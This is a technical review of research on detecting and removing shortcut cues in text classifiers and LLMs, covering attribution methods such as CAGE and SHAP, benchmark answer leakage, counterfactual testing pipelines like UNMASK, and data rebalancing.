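These figures come from one model and one explanation method, with answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not hold for longer answers. But they show that the choice can affect whether a cue stands out. For a classifier built on an LLM, it is safest to request the label immediately, because if the model first writes several sentences of reasoning, a cue in the review may influence the label mainly through those sentences.

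### Following a cue through the model's reasoning

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that input evidence can affect a later prediction both directly and through intermediate reasoning tokens. Holding the generated text fixed hides the indirect influence.

Suppose an LLM reads a review containing an actor's name, writes "The reviewer admires the cast", and then answers "positive". The name may have little direct effect on the answer but a large effect on the sentence written before it. An explanation that holds that sentence fixed and assigns relevance only to the prompt would make the name look unimportant.

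*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that includes both routes. It uses an ordinary relevance method to score everything that came before each generated sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the others so that the scores for each generated sentence add to one. Finally, it multiplies the scores along each route from the prompt to the answer and adds the results.

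Suppose the answer "positive" receives 10% of its relevance directly from the name, 20% from the rest of the review and 70% from the generated sentence. That sentence receives 80% of its own relevance from the name and 20% from the rest. The totals are:

name = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

rest of the review = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34

The name is responsible for about two thirds of the total. Counting only the direct scores would give it 0.1 of 0.3, or one third. For longer answers, CAGE adds up all the routes with one matrix formula:

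*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Each entry in *A* is the direct influence of one piece of text on another. *A*² covers influence through one intermediate step, and higher powers cover longer routes. *I* is the identity matrix, and *Y* contains the total influence.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They combined it with five relevance methods and four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In 17 of the 20 combinations, CAGE distributed relevance over the necessary sentences better than direct scores did. Their standard, that each necessary sentence should receive a similar share, is debatable because a model might not use the sentences equally, even if it needs them all.

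They also deleted sentences from the problems, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. The probability fell faster with CAGE's rankings in all 40 comparisons, and the average improvement was 16%. This is better evidence because it depends on the model's response rather than an assumption about how the model ought to reason.

CAGE has drawbacks for finding shortcuts. Because it discards negative scores, it can't show that a word counted against the label. It also scales the prompt's scores for each output to add up to one, however strongly the prompt affects that output, so the scores show each cue's share of the influence but not how much the model relies on it.

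### Predicting benchmark answers from simple text features

Shortcuts can also make LLMs look more capable than they are on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tested whether a very simple classifier could predict the correct answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from the wording of the questions. The benchmarks covered subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning.

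The classifiers were logistic regressions that used single words, pairs of words or measures such as readability. A classifier of this kind can't carry out the reasoning that the benchmarks are meant to test. The researchers trained it on some of the questions and tested it on others, using Cohen's kappa to measure its success:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

A kappa of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and 0.6 to 80%.

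Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on two of them, a legal test called Corporate Lobbying and a spatial reasoning test called SpaceNLI. The wording of these questions clearly contains cues to the answers.

This does not show that LLMs use the cues. The simple classifiers learned them from the benchmark's own questions and answers, which an LLM that is only prompted may not have seen. The LLM could have learned the same cues if its training data included the benchmark or something similar, but showing this would require separate evidence.

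Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for such evidence in the results of 44 LLMs from 11 developers. They divided the test questions into those the simple classifier answered correctly and those it got wrong. An LLM that relies on the same cues should do better on the first group.

Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on that group. After correction for testing 11 developers, the p-values were 0.059 for Meta and OpenAI and 0.089 for the other two, so none was below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and little or none for the remaining five developers. Several developers had only two models in the study, tested on just five benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

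Even a clear difference could also arise because the questions that the simple classifier answers correctly are easier for a model that reasons properly. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that alter the questions, as Niven and Kao did when they negated the claims in their argument test.

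## What relevance explanations miss

In the tests with planted tokens, the researchers knew which token an explanation should highlight. A developer inspecting a new classifier usually has only a set of heatmaps and must notice that something in them is wrong.

### When nobody knows the cue

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with images. The models sorted X-rays of hands by age group, X-rays of knees by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. To create a shortcut, the researchers gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

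They then checked that the models used the cues. They took pictures that a model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85%. In a normal model, the share was below 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers compared heatmaps with an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

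- **Known cue:** a spurious model's heatmap for a picture with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for a picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would warn the user.
- **False alarm:** the heatmaps of both models for a picture with the cue. A high value is bad here too.

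The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes gradients back through the network.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
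| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but none marked the blur. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, yet its heatmaps for untagged pictures looked much the same whether or not the model relied on tags. The methods also put relevance on the tag in normal models, and Clark and colleagues later found the same with logos.

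For the other three methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar when the cue was unknown. This difference rarely helps in practice, because a developer with one model has no second heatmap for comparison, and heatmaps from two normal models from different training runs would also differ somewhat.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, and the third method shows the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction.

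| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. The heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model. Even with a warning, only the participants who used TCAV rejected it.

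Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. They trained 100 models with a cue and 100 without it on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model had produced it. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right for 72–83% of new heatmaps in one collection and 99–100% in another. In the second collection, it was almost as accurate on pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class.

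However, this classifier had learned from 70 models with the cue and 70 without it. Someone looking for an unknown cue has no such examples, so the result doesn't show that they could find it. Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity index. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

Neither study used text. In the closest experiment with text, graduate students usually failed to name a planted word. Their task was easier than most developers' because they knew that there was a cue and that it was a word.

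### Biases that come from the method

Unknown cues are harder to find if the explanation method tends to highlight certain tokens or positions anyway. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured this tendency by training models on artificial 20-token sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the third had 20 different punctuation marks in random order.

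They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each on 8,000 sequences per dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded the highest-scoring token in each test sequence. If neither the model nor the method favoured any position, each of the 20 positions would come first equally often. They measured the departure from equal shares with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

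JS(*P*, *U*) = √[½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*U* ‖ *M*)], where *M* = ½(*P* + *U*)

Here *P* contains the observed shares and *U* contains equal shares. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) for the first term and Σ *U* log₂(*U*/*M*) for the second. A distance of 0 means no bias, and a method that always chose the first of 20 positions would score 0.92. The table shows the range across the three datasets.

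| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 | 0.04–0.34 | 0.01–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18–0.37 | 0.05–0.36 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.04–0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11–0.23 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.10–0.18 |
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.03–0.23 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most cases. With ModernBERT and the sequences of full stops and commas, they heavily favoured the first token. Integrated gradients had less position bias there but favoured full stops over commas by about 62% to 38%, a distance of 0.10. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

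These figures combine the biases of the method and the model. A model with random labels can still respond more strongly to the first token, and a faithful explanation would highlight that token. Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must contribute to the bias because they give different results for the same model. That is plausible, but the results can also differ because the methods measure different things, such as sensitivity and contribution.

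Common faithfulness checks remove the highest-scoring token, or keep only that token, and measure how much the prediction changes. These checks could not show that plain gradients were the most biased method, because the models had learned nothing useful and their predictions hardly changed whichever method scored the tokens.

The biases were smaller when the model had something to learn. In a second experiment, each text had three sentences, and either all of them described a cause and effect or none did. The researchers used every order of the three sentences, so position did not predict the label. Both models scored above 0.98 on the F1 measure of accuracy, and the explanations favoured particular sentence positions only slightly. For BERT, they favoured the last sentence. BERT may actually have relied on that sentence more, because all three pointed to the same label and a model could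 classify the text correctly from the last one alone.

This may explain why the gradient norm did so well with planted tokens in BERT while plain gradients did badly here. A cue may need to be strong to outweigh a method's bias. BERT explanations could also give a copyright line at the end of a review slightly more relevance just because of its position.

### Relevance on words that carry no information

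The gendered plot summaries of Wilming and colleagues also show how much relevance falls on words that carry no information about the label. In one of the two datasets, all the gendered words change between versions, so "her Aunt" becomes "his Uncle". In the other, only words that refer to the subject change, so "her Aunt" becomes "his Aunt". An explanation's score is the share of relevance on the changed words.

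Most methods scored below 0.25 on the dataset with fewer changes, meaning that more than three quarters of their relevance fell on words that do not indicate the label by themselves. Randomly assigned relevance would also score above zero, since a short sentence may have two changed words out of seven. No method matched a simple baseline that ignored the model and used the covariance between each word and the label.

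Some of the misplaced relevance may faithfully reflect what the model uses. In the harder dataset, "Aunt" doesn't indicate the label, but it could help the model work out which pronoun refers to the subject. Wilming and colleagues accept that models use such words, called suppressors, but they also attribute misplaced relevance to gender stereotypes that BERT learned in pretraining.

To study the stereotypes, researchers trained different parts of BERT. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, explanations improved most when training updated the token embeddings but not the attention layers. Updating the whole model helped less, although accuracy was at least 99.7% either way. They conclude that the original embeddings contain much of the bias.

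Another possible explanation is that when the attention layers can't change, training has to store more of the information about gender in the embeddings of the gendered words. Methods that multiply gradients by embedding values could then give those words more relevance, even if the stereotypes remained. Deciding between the two explanations would require checking whether relevance moved away specifically from stereotyped words such as "kitchen".

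### Cues that are missing from the text

A token heatmap cannot show a missing watermark, as the arithmetic for the constructed reviews showed. But a missing word might still have a detectable effect inside the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) looked for such effects in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

In one study, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. They trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, then used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's contribution.

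Each edit in the test either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral one. The test measured whether the scores for the edited sentence identified the features that the edit had changed. The AUROC is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one.

| Edit | AUROC of SHAP | Edits that moved GPT-2's output in the expected direction |
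|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 0.792 | 70% |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 77% |

SHAP found the effects of added sentiment fairly well but performed close to chance after a deletion. Yet the deletions shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

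The comparison is not quite fair to deletions, because an added clause is a larger edit than a deleted word and comes at the end of the sentence, near the last token, where the researchers read the features. A fairer test would add and delete the same clause in the same place. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Because it scores internal features, it is only indirect evidence about token heatmaps.

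In the same study, Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against trusting a result because several methods agree. When the classifier on top of GPT-2's features was a small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's measured effect. The rankings also did not predict the effect's direction. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explained the added classifier, while the effects were measured in GPT-2's own output.

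Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. An unusual explanation may therefore deserve extra suspicion, but agreement among the other methods doesn't show that they are right.

### Cues that are not words

Some cues are in the text but do not belong to any particular token. Suppose long reviews in the training data are mostly positive, and a classifier adds 0.01 to the log-odds for every token. The length of a 300-token review then adds 3.0, twice as much as the word "drags" subtracts (1.5). But the heatmap spreads this 3.0 over all the tokens, 0.01 each, so "drags" appears to be the most important word. A writing style can spread its effect over a text in the same way.

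Overlap between two sentences causes a different problem, because the cue is a relation between tokens. Imagine two classifiers that look for the word "senators" in a pair of sentences. One adds 1 to the entailment score only if both sentences contain the word. The other adds 0.5 for each sentence that contains it. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 when the word is present in each sentence, the two rules are

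*f* = *x*₁*x*₂  and  *g* = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each occurrence a score of 0.5 in both classifiers, so the heatmaps are identical even though only the first classifier uses overlap. Deleting one occurrence would distinguish the classifiers, since *f* would fall by 1 and *g* by 0.5, but a reader would have to suspect overlap to interpret that difference.

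In HANS, where the overlap is complete, even a faithful heatmap may highlight most of the words without showing what they have in common.

### Adding influential training examples

The method in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that highlights words in influential training examples can help to show what such words have in common. If *I* estimates the influence of a training example with text *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ on the prediction for a test example *z*, one version scores the training tokens with the gradient

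∂*I*(*z*, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Other versions retrieve the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the test example's. This can reveal overlap because ordinary training pairs also contain words that are not shared. A reader can see the pattern if most of the highlighted words are shared.

The researchers compared the combined method with its two parts on four cues.

| Cue | Token scores alone | Influential examples alone | Combined |
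|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in film reviews | 64–78% | 0% | 48–99% |
| Word overlap in sentence pairs | Not applicable | 32% | 38–81% |
| Punctuation and common words in tweets | Found | Not found | Found |
| Form of a yes/no question | Not found | Found | Found |

For ratings, the percentages show how often a number was among the top five tokens. For overlap, they show how often the top token in a retrieved training pair appeared in both sentences. Random choice scored 16.7% on overlap.

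The overlap results are less impressive than they look. Treating all tokens in the influential examples as equally important gave 32%, and adding token scores raised this only to 38–40%. The versions that retrieved similar examples reached 72–81%, but the study gives no equal-weight figure for them. Some of their success may come from retrieving pairs that already overlap a lot.

The question form was a new discovery. In BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential examples for a question such as "Is X the same as Y?" often had the same form. The researchers changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of BERT's predictions changed. Rewording the original questions as "Is X and Y the same?" should have changed no predictions, but 10% changed. BERT was clearly not processing the questions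 properly. This is not a spurious correlation in the strict sense, however, because the question form does not make either answer more likely.

The evidence that this method helps people find unknown cues is still limited. The graduate students failed to name the planted word more than half the time with it, though they succeeded only 3.7% of the time with influential examples alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the main drawback is that the method needs validation data that expose the cue. With the Chinese copyright line, an analyst could start from negative reviews containing the line that the classifier mislabels as positive. If the line appears only in positive reviews, the held-out data contain no such errors.

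The method might also help when a watermark is missing, because it can highlight a token that occurs only in the training examples. For a positive review without the watermark, the training examples that counted most strongly against a negative label might include positive reviews with it. None of the four tests used a missing cue, so whether this works is still unknown.

### Adding up scores over a whole collection

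Because a watermark repeats, it may stand out in a whole collection even if it is easy to overlook in one review. In the constructed reviews, each of the watermark's six fragments scores only 0.46 per review but appears in 500 reviews, for a total of about 230. If "superb" scores 2.0 in each of 22 reviews, its total is only 44.

The ranking depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging per occurrence puts "superb" ahead by 2.0 to 0.46, though a word that happened to get one very high score could rank above both. Adding up the scores favours common tokens. If full stops score just 0.03 each but occur 10,000 times, their total is 300, more than any fragment of the mark. A method's bias towards punctuation would also add up over the collection.

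*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) addresses the problem of rare words. It averages each token's attention scores over a corpus and then subtracts a penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ / log(1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the token's count and λ sets the size of the penalty. With natural logarithms, a token that occurs once loses 1.44λ, while one that occurs 500 times loses 0.16λ. The method then compares the important tokens across datasets and alters the text to separate spurious tokens from genuine ones. Its reliance on attention is a weakness because attention can miss even a perfect cue, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues found with articles in beer reviews.

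*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) objects that collecting several datasets for the same task can be expensive, and uses the original pretrained model for comparison instead. It reports that spurious tokens gain too much importance because fine-tuning wrongly aligns them with genuine ones in the embedding space. In the constructed reviews, fine-tuning would have moved the fragments of the copyright line close to words such as "excellent".

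Aggregation has had some success with cues that nobody planted, such as "you" and "the" in the tweets, but the results depend heavily on the relevance method. For ratings in film reviews, Ebert and colleagues got a useful group with the gradient norm but not with integrated gradients.

Counting the words that correlate with each label can also find a repeated string. In the study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, one such count put a number among its top five tokens for film reviews. The count doesn't use a model, so it can't show whether a classifier uses the string. Relevance scores summed by token do reflect the model, but they don't include a score for a missing mark, the length of a review or the overlap between two sentences.

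## Testing whether a highlighted cue is used, and removing it

A high relevance score is only a reason to suspect that the model uses a cue, so the next step is to change the cue and run the model again.

Suppose a heatmap of the constructed film reviews highlights the Chinese copyright line. An analyst edits *n* reviews and records how each edit changes the probability of the positive label:

Δᵢ = *p*(positive | edited review *i*) − *p*(positive | original review *i*)

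Each review needs its own edited copy because the site with the line publishes mostly favourable reviews. Marked reviews would get higher probabilities than unmarked ones even from a model that ignored the line. A paired *t*-test then checks whether the average change could be due to chance:

*t* = mean(Δ) / (SD(Δ) / √*n*)

### Deletion, insertion and replacement

Deleting the line from the mildly negative marked review lowers the classifier's probability that the review is positive from 60% to 8%. A drop like this shows that the line affects the prediction and wasn't merely highlighted in the heatmap. But deletion also shortens the review, and the test can miss a cue that also appears elsewhere in the review, such as the site's name.

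The analyst can avoid the second problem by inserting the line into negative reviews from other sites, which contain neither cue. Because the wording of these reviews is unfavourable, it can't explain a change to "positive". The test works best on mildly negative reviews. The line adds 2.77 to the log-odds of every review, but this raises the probability of "positive" by 52 points when the wording contributes −1.0 and by only 6 points when it contributes −4.0. The change in log-odds is therefore worth recording too.

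An inserted line might have an effect only because it is a footer or adds length. To check this, the analyst replaces it with a neutral English footer of the same number of tokens. If the probability stays high, the model is responding to footers or length. Replacing the line with a different Chinese phrase of the same length tests whether any Chinese text has the same effect. If both replacements lower the probability as much as deletion does, the effect is specific to this line. Making the same edits with a control model shows how much the line affects a classifier that has learned nothing from it.

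### When deletion produces unnatural text

Deleting a word to test whether a classifier uses it can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Removing a copyright line leaves an ordinary review, but removing "acting" from "The acting was dull" leaves "The was dull". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an analyst replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the outputs. Every word is therefore compared with a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so do the importance scores. Masking a word does change the output, but the change partly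 reflects things the model did not learn from the data.

Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from test sentences in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. Using the mask token, or hiding tokens from the attention layers, reduced accuracy least. Setting the embeddings to zero reduced it by up to 10 points more. Filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions often reduced it by over 10 points more, perhaps because the new words carried misleading evidence. Training models on texts with missing tokens made them up to 22.9 points more robust and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. But this training has to happen before deployment because, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, results from a retrained model don't necessarily apply to the deployed one.

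The problem is smaller when the edit is short. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting a single token lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points. Instruction-tuned LLMs may be more sensitive. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that erasing, masking or hiding important tokens often produced inputs outside the normal range for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, but having a second language model rewrite the text did not.

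### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

Ravuru and Srivastava use rewriting in UNMASK, a pipeline that also searches for the cues, so nobody has to suspect them in advance. GPT-4o processes 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can run on any text. For MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and faulty code.

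The next stage keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. It measures the correlation with the odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the label with the cue) / (odds of the label without it)

For example, 83% of the held-out sentence pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second are contradictions. The odds of contradiction are 4.9 to 1 for these pairs and about 0.5 to 1 for other pairs, so the odds ratio is 10.

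The pipeline then takes the ten highest-scoring patterns and checks examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the model predicts the cue's label unusually often on these examples, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without being given the intended answer. The cue counts as used if removing it lowers the average probability of its label by more than 3 points, with *p* below 0.01.

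| Cue in MNLI | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, three versions | Entailment | 3.1–3.5 | 11.4–15.0 | Both models |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | Both models |
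| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The last row leaves open whether BERT uses the cue, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it as evidence that a model can ignore a very strong correlation. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed. This cue failed because it is rare, which left only 27 pairs to test. With so few, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 0.05 threshold. An effect with the same average and spread would have needed roughly 70 pairs to reach *p* = 0.01.

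The three cues that only BERT used are better evidence that a cue can correlate with the label without a classifier relying on it. RoBERTa's probability changed by less than 3 points on the same rewritten pairs.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten inference pairs and found that five no longer matched the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If the correct label changes in one pair in ten, even a perfect model's probability could fall by several points on average. But RoBERTa should have responded to these label changes too, so they probably don't explain much of BERT's fall for those three cues.

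Rewriting can also leave part of a cue behind. In one example, the second sentence says that temples in Nepal can't take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The rewritten version uses "cannot" and "unknown". Neither word is on the pipeline's list of negations, so the code treats the negation as removed. BERT might still respond to "cannot", and the test would then understate how much it relies on negation in general.

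### Why no sentiment word passed

UNMASK also found ten groups of words that correlated strongly with the label in each of two film-review collections, SST-2 and IMDB. Five groups in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test, but none passed. Removing them lowered BERT's probability by an average of only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 points in IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words such as "superb" express what the task measures. That is a good reason not to call the words spurious, but it doesn't explain the lack of an effect. If a model properly uses "superb", its output should change when the word is removed without a replacement. The rewriting probably prevented this change by replacing the word with other praise, such as "a film I would gladly see again" for "a superb film".

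The result doesn't support the paper's further suggestion that the models have learned to ignore these words, because long reviews also contain other evidence and small changes are hard to see when a prediction is confident. When the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase the corresponding directions from BERT's hidden states, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. BERT therefore needed some of the information that the words share with the rest of the review.

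In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of all. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because these insults express toxicity much as "superb" expresses praise. A cue can therefore pass the test even if it is a genuine part of the task.

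Besides the difficulty of removing one cue at a time, the paper acknowledges that the pipeline can find only cues that a line of code can detect, which excludes topic and writing style. The sentiment results come from one training run of one model. A Chinese copyright line would be an easy case, since it is simple to detect with code and to delete without changing the opinions in the text.

### Using relevance scores to choose the edits

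*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) starts from relevance scores instead. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for the new input.

The study tested models that classified SST-2 texts by sentiment, AG News articles by topic, and GitHub software issues as bugs, requests or questions. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B, one with a classification layer and one that generated the label as text. They selected a high-scoring word in a correctly classified text and either deleted it or had a language model weaken it, for example by changing "superb" to "good". In other tests they inserted distracting words.

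Two automatic filters then rejected edits that changed the meaning or made the text much less fluent. On SST-2, deleting the most relevant word changed 17.6% of DistilBERT's labels, but only 1.7% of deletions both changed the label and passed the filters. Human judges rated 19% of the deletions they checked as both fluent and faithful to the label, compared with 74% of the language model's weakened versions.

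The table shows how often those weakened versions changed the label and passed the filters. The researchers chose the words by occlusion, which masks one word at a time.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| BART-large | 2.3% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5, classification layer | 2.8% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5, generated label | 1.8% | 14.4% | 5.9% |

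The average is 4.6% when the researchers chose words by relevance score and 3.9% when they chose words at random, so the scores helped only a little. The paper's main result is that its approach found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler edits. Most of that advantage came from having a language model write the edits, because the same kind of edits to random words would have found about twice as many failures as the simpler edits.

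One of the failures closely resembled the Chinese line. News classifiers relied on the names of agencies such as AFP, AP and Reuters, which show where a story came from but give little information about its subject. Removing "(AFP)" from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. On GitHub, removing the word "bug" often changed the predicted label even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. That case resembles the ratings in film reviews, because the writer states the answer in the text.

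Not every failure reveals a shortcut. For example, the paper lists changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" as an acceptable edit, but a classifier could reasonably switch to "negative" after that change.

### Cleaning and balancing the data

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the simplest repair is to delete the cue from the training texts and train again. This works for a copyright line, but not for a word such as "not", whose meaning matters for the classification. The alternative is to balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

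Of the 1,000 constructed reviews, 400 positive and 100 negative ones have the mark, while 100 positive and 400 negative ones lack it. Keeping 100 reviews from each of these four groups makes the mark uninformative but discards 600 reviews. Counting each review in the two small groups four times also removes the correlation without discarding any reviews, though the model is then trained on the same few texts repeatedly.

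Balancing a real dataset can mean discarding much more data. *Just Train Twice* (2021) defines the negation cue in MNLI as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), only 1,521 of the 68,897 entailments contain it. Discarding examples until all six combinations of label and cue were equally common would leave at most about 9,000 of some 206,000 pairs.

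New examples can restore the balance instead. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to rewrite SNLI pairs whose second sentence contained a phrase such as "nobody is". The model changed only the first sentence, so that the pair's correct label changed. The phrase then appeared equally often with two opposing labels.

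The test measured how often ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, got both members of such a pair right. Further training on the new pairs raised this rate from 63.5% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4% to 84.1%. Adding an equal number of original examples to the training data kept the whole gain and limited the loss to one point. Because the same procedure produced the test pairs, part of the gain may come from the model learning that kind of rewriting.

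### Retraining only the last layer

A model may have learned the right features but given the cue too much weight in its last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a repair for this case that takes little compute. The method keeps the model's existing hidden states and fits new last-layer weights on data in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.

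Ravuru and Srivastava did this for CivilComments, where comments mentioning groups such as Muslims or gay people are toxic more often than others. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups that each combine one of eight identities with one of the two labels. Earlier work needed people to label the identities, but UNMASK's patterns included words for six of the eight without such labels. The researchers used these patterns to build the balanced data. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published result of 70.1% that used hand-labelled groups. Its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

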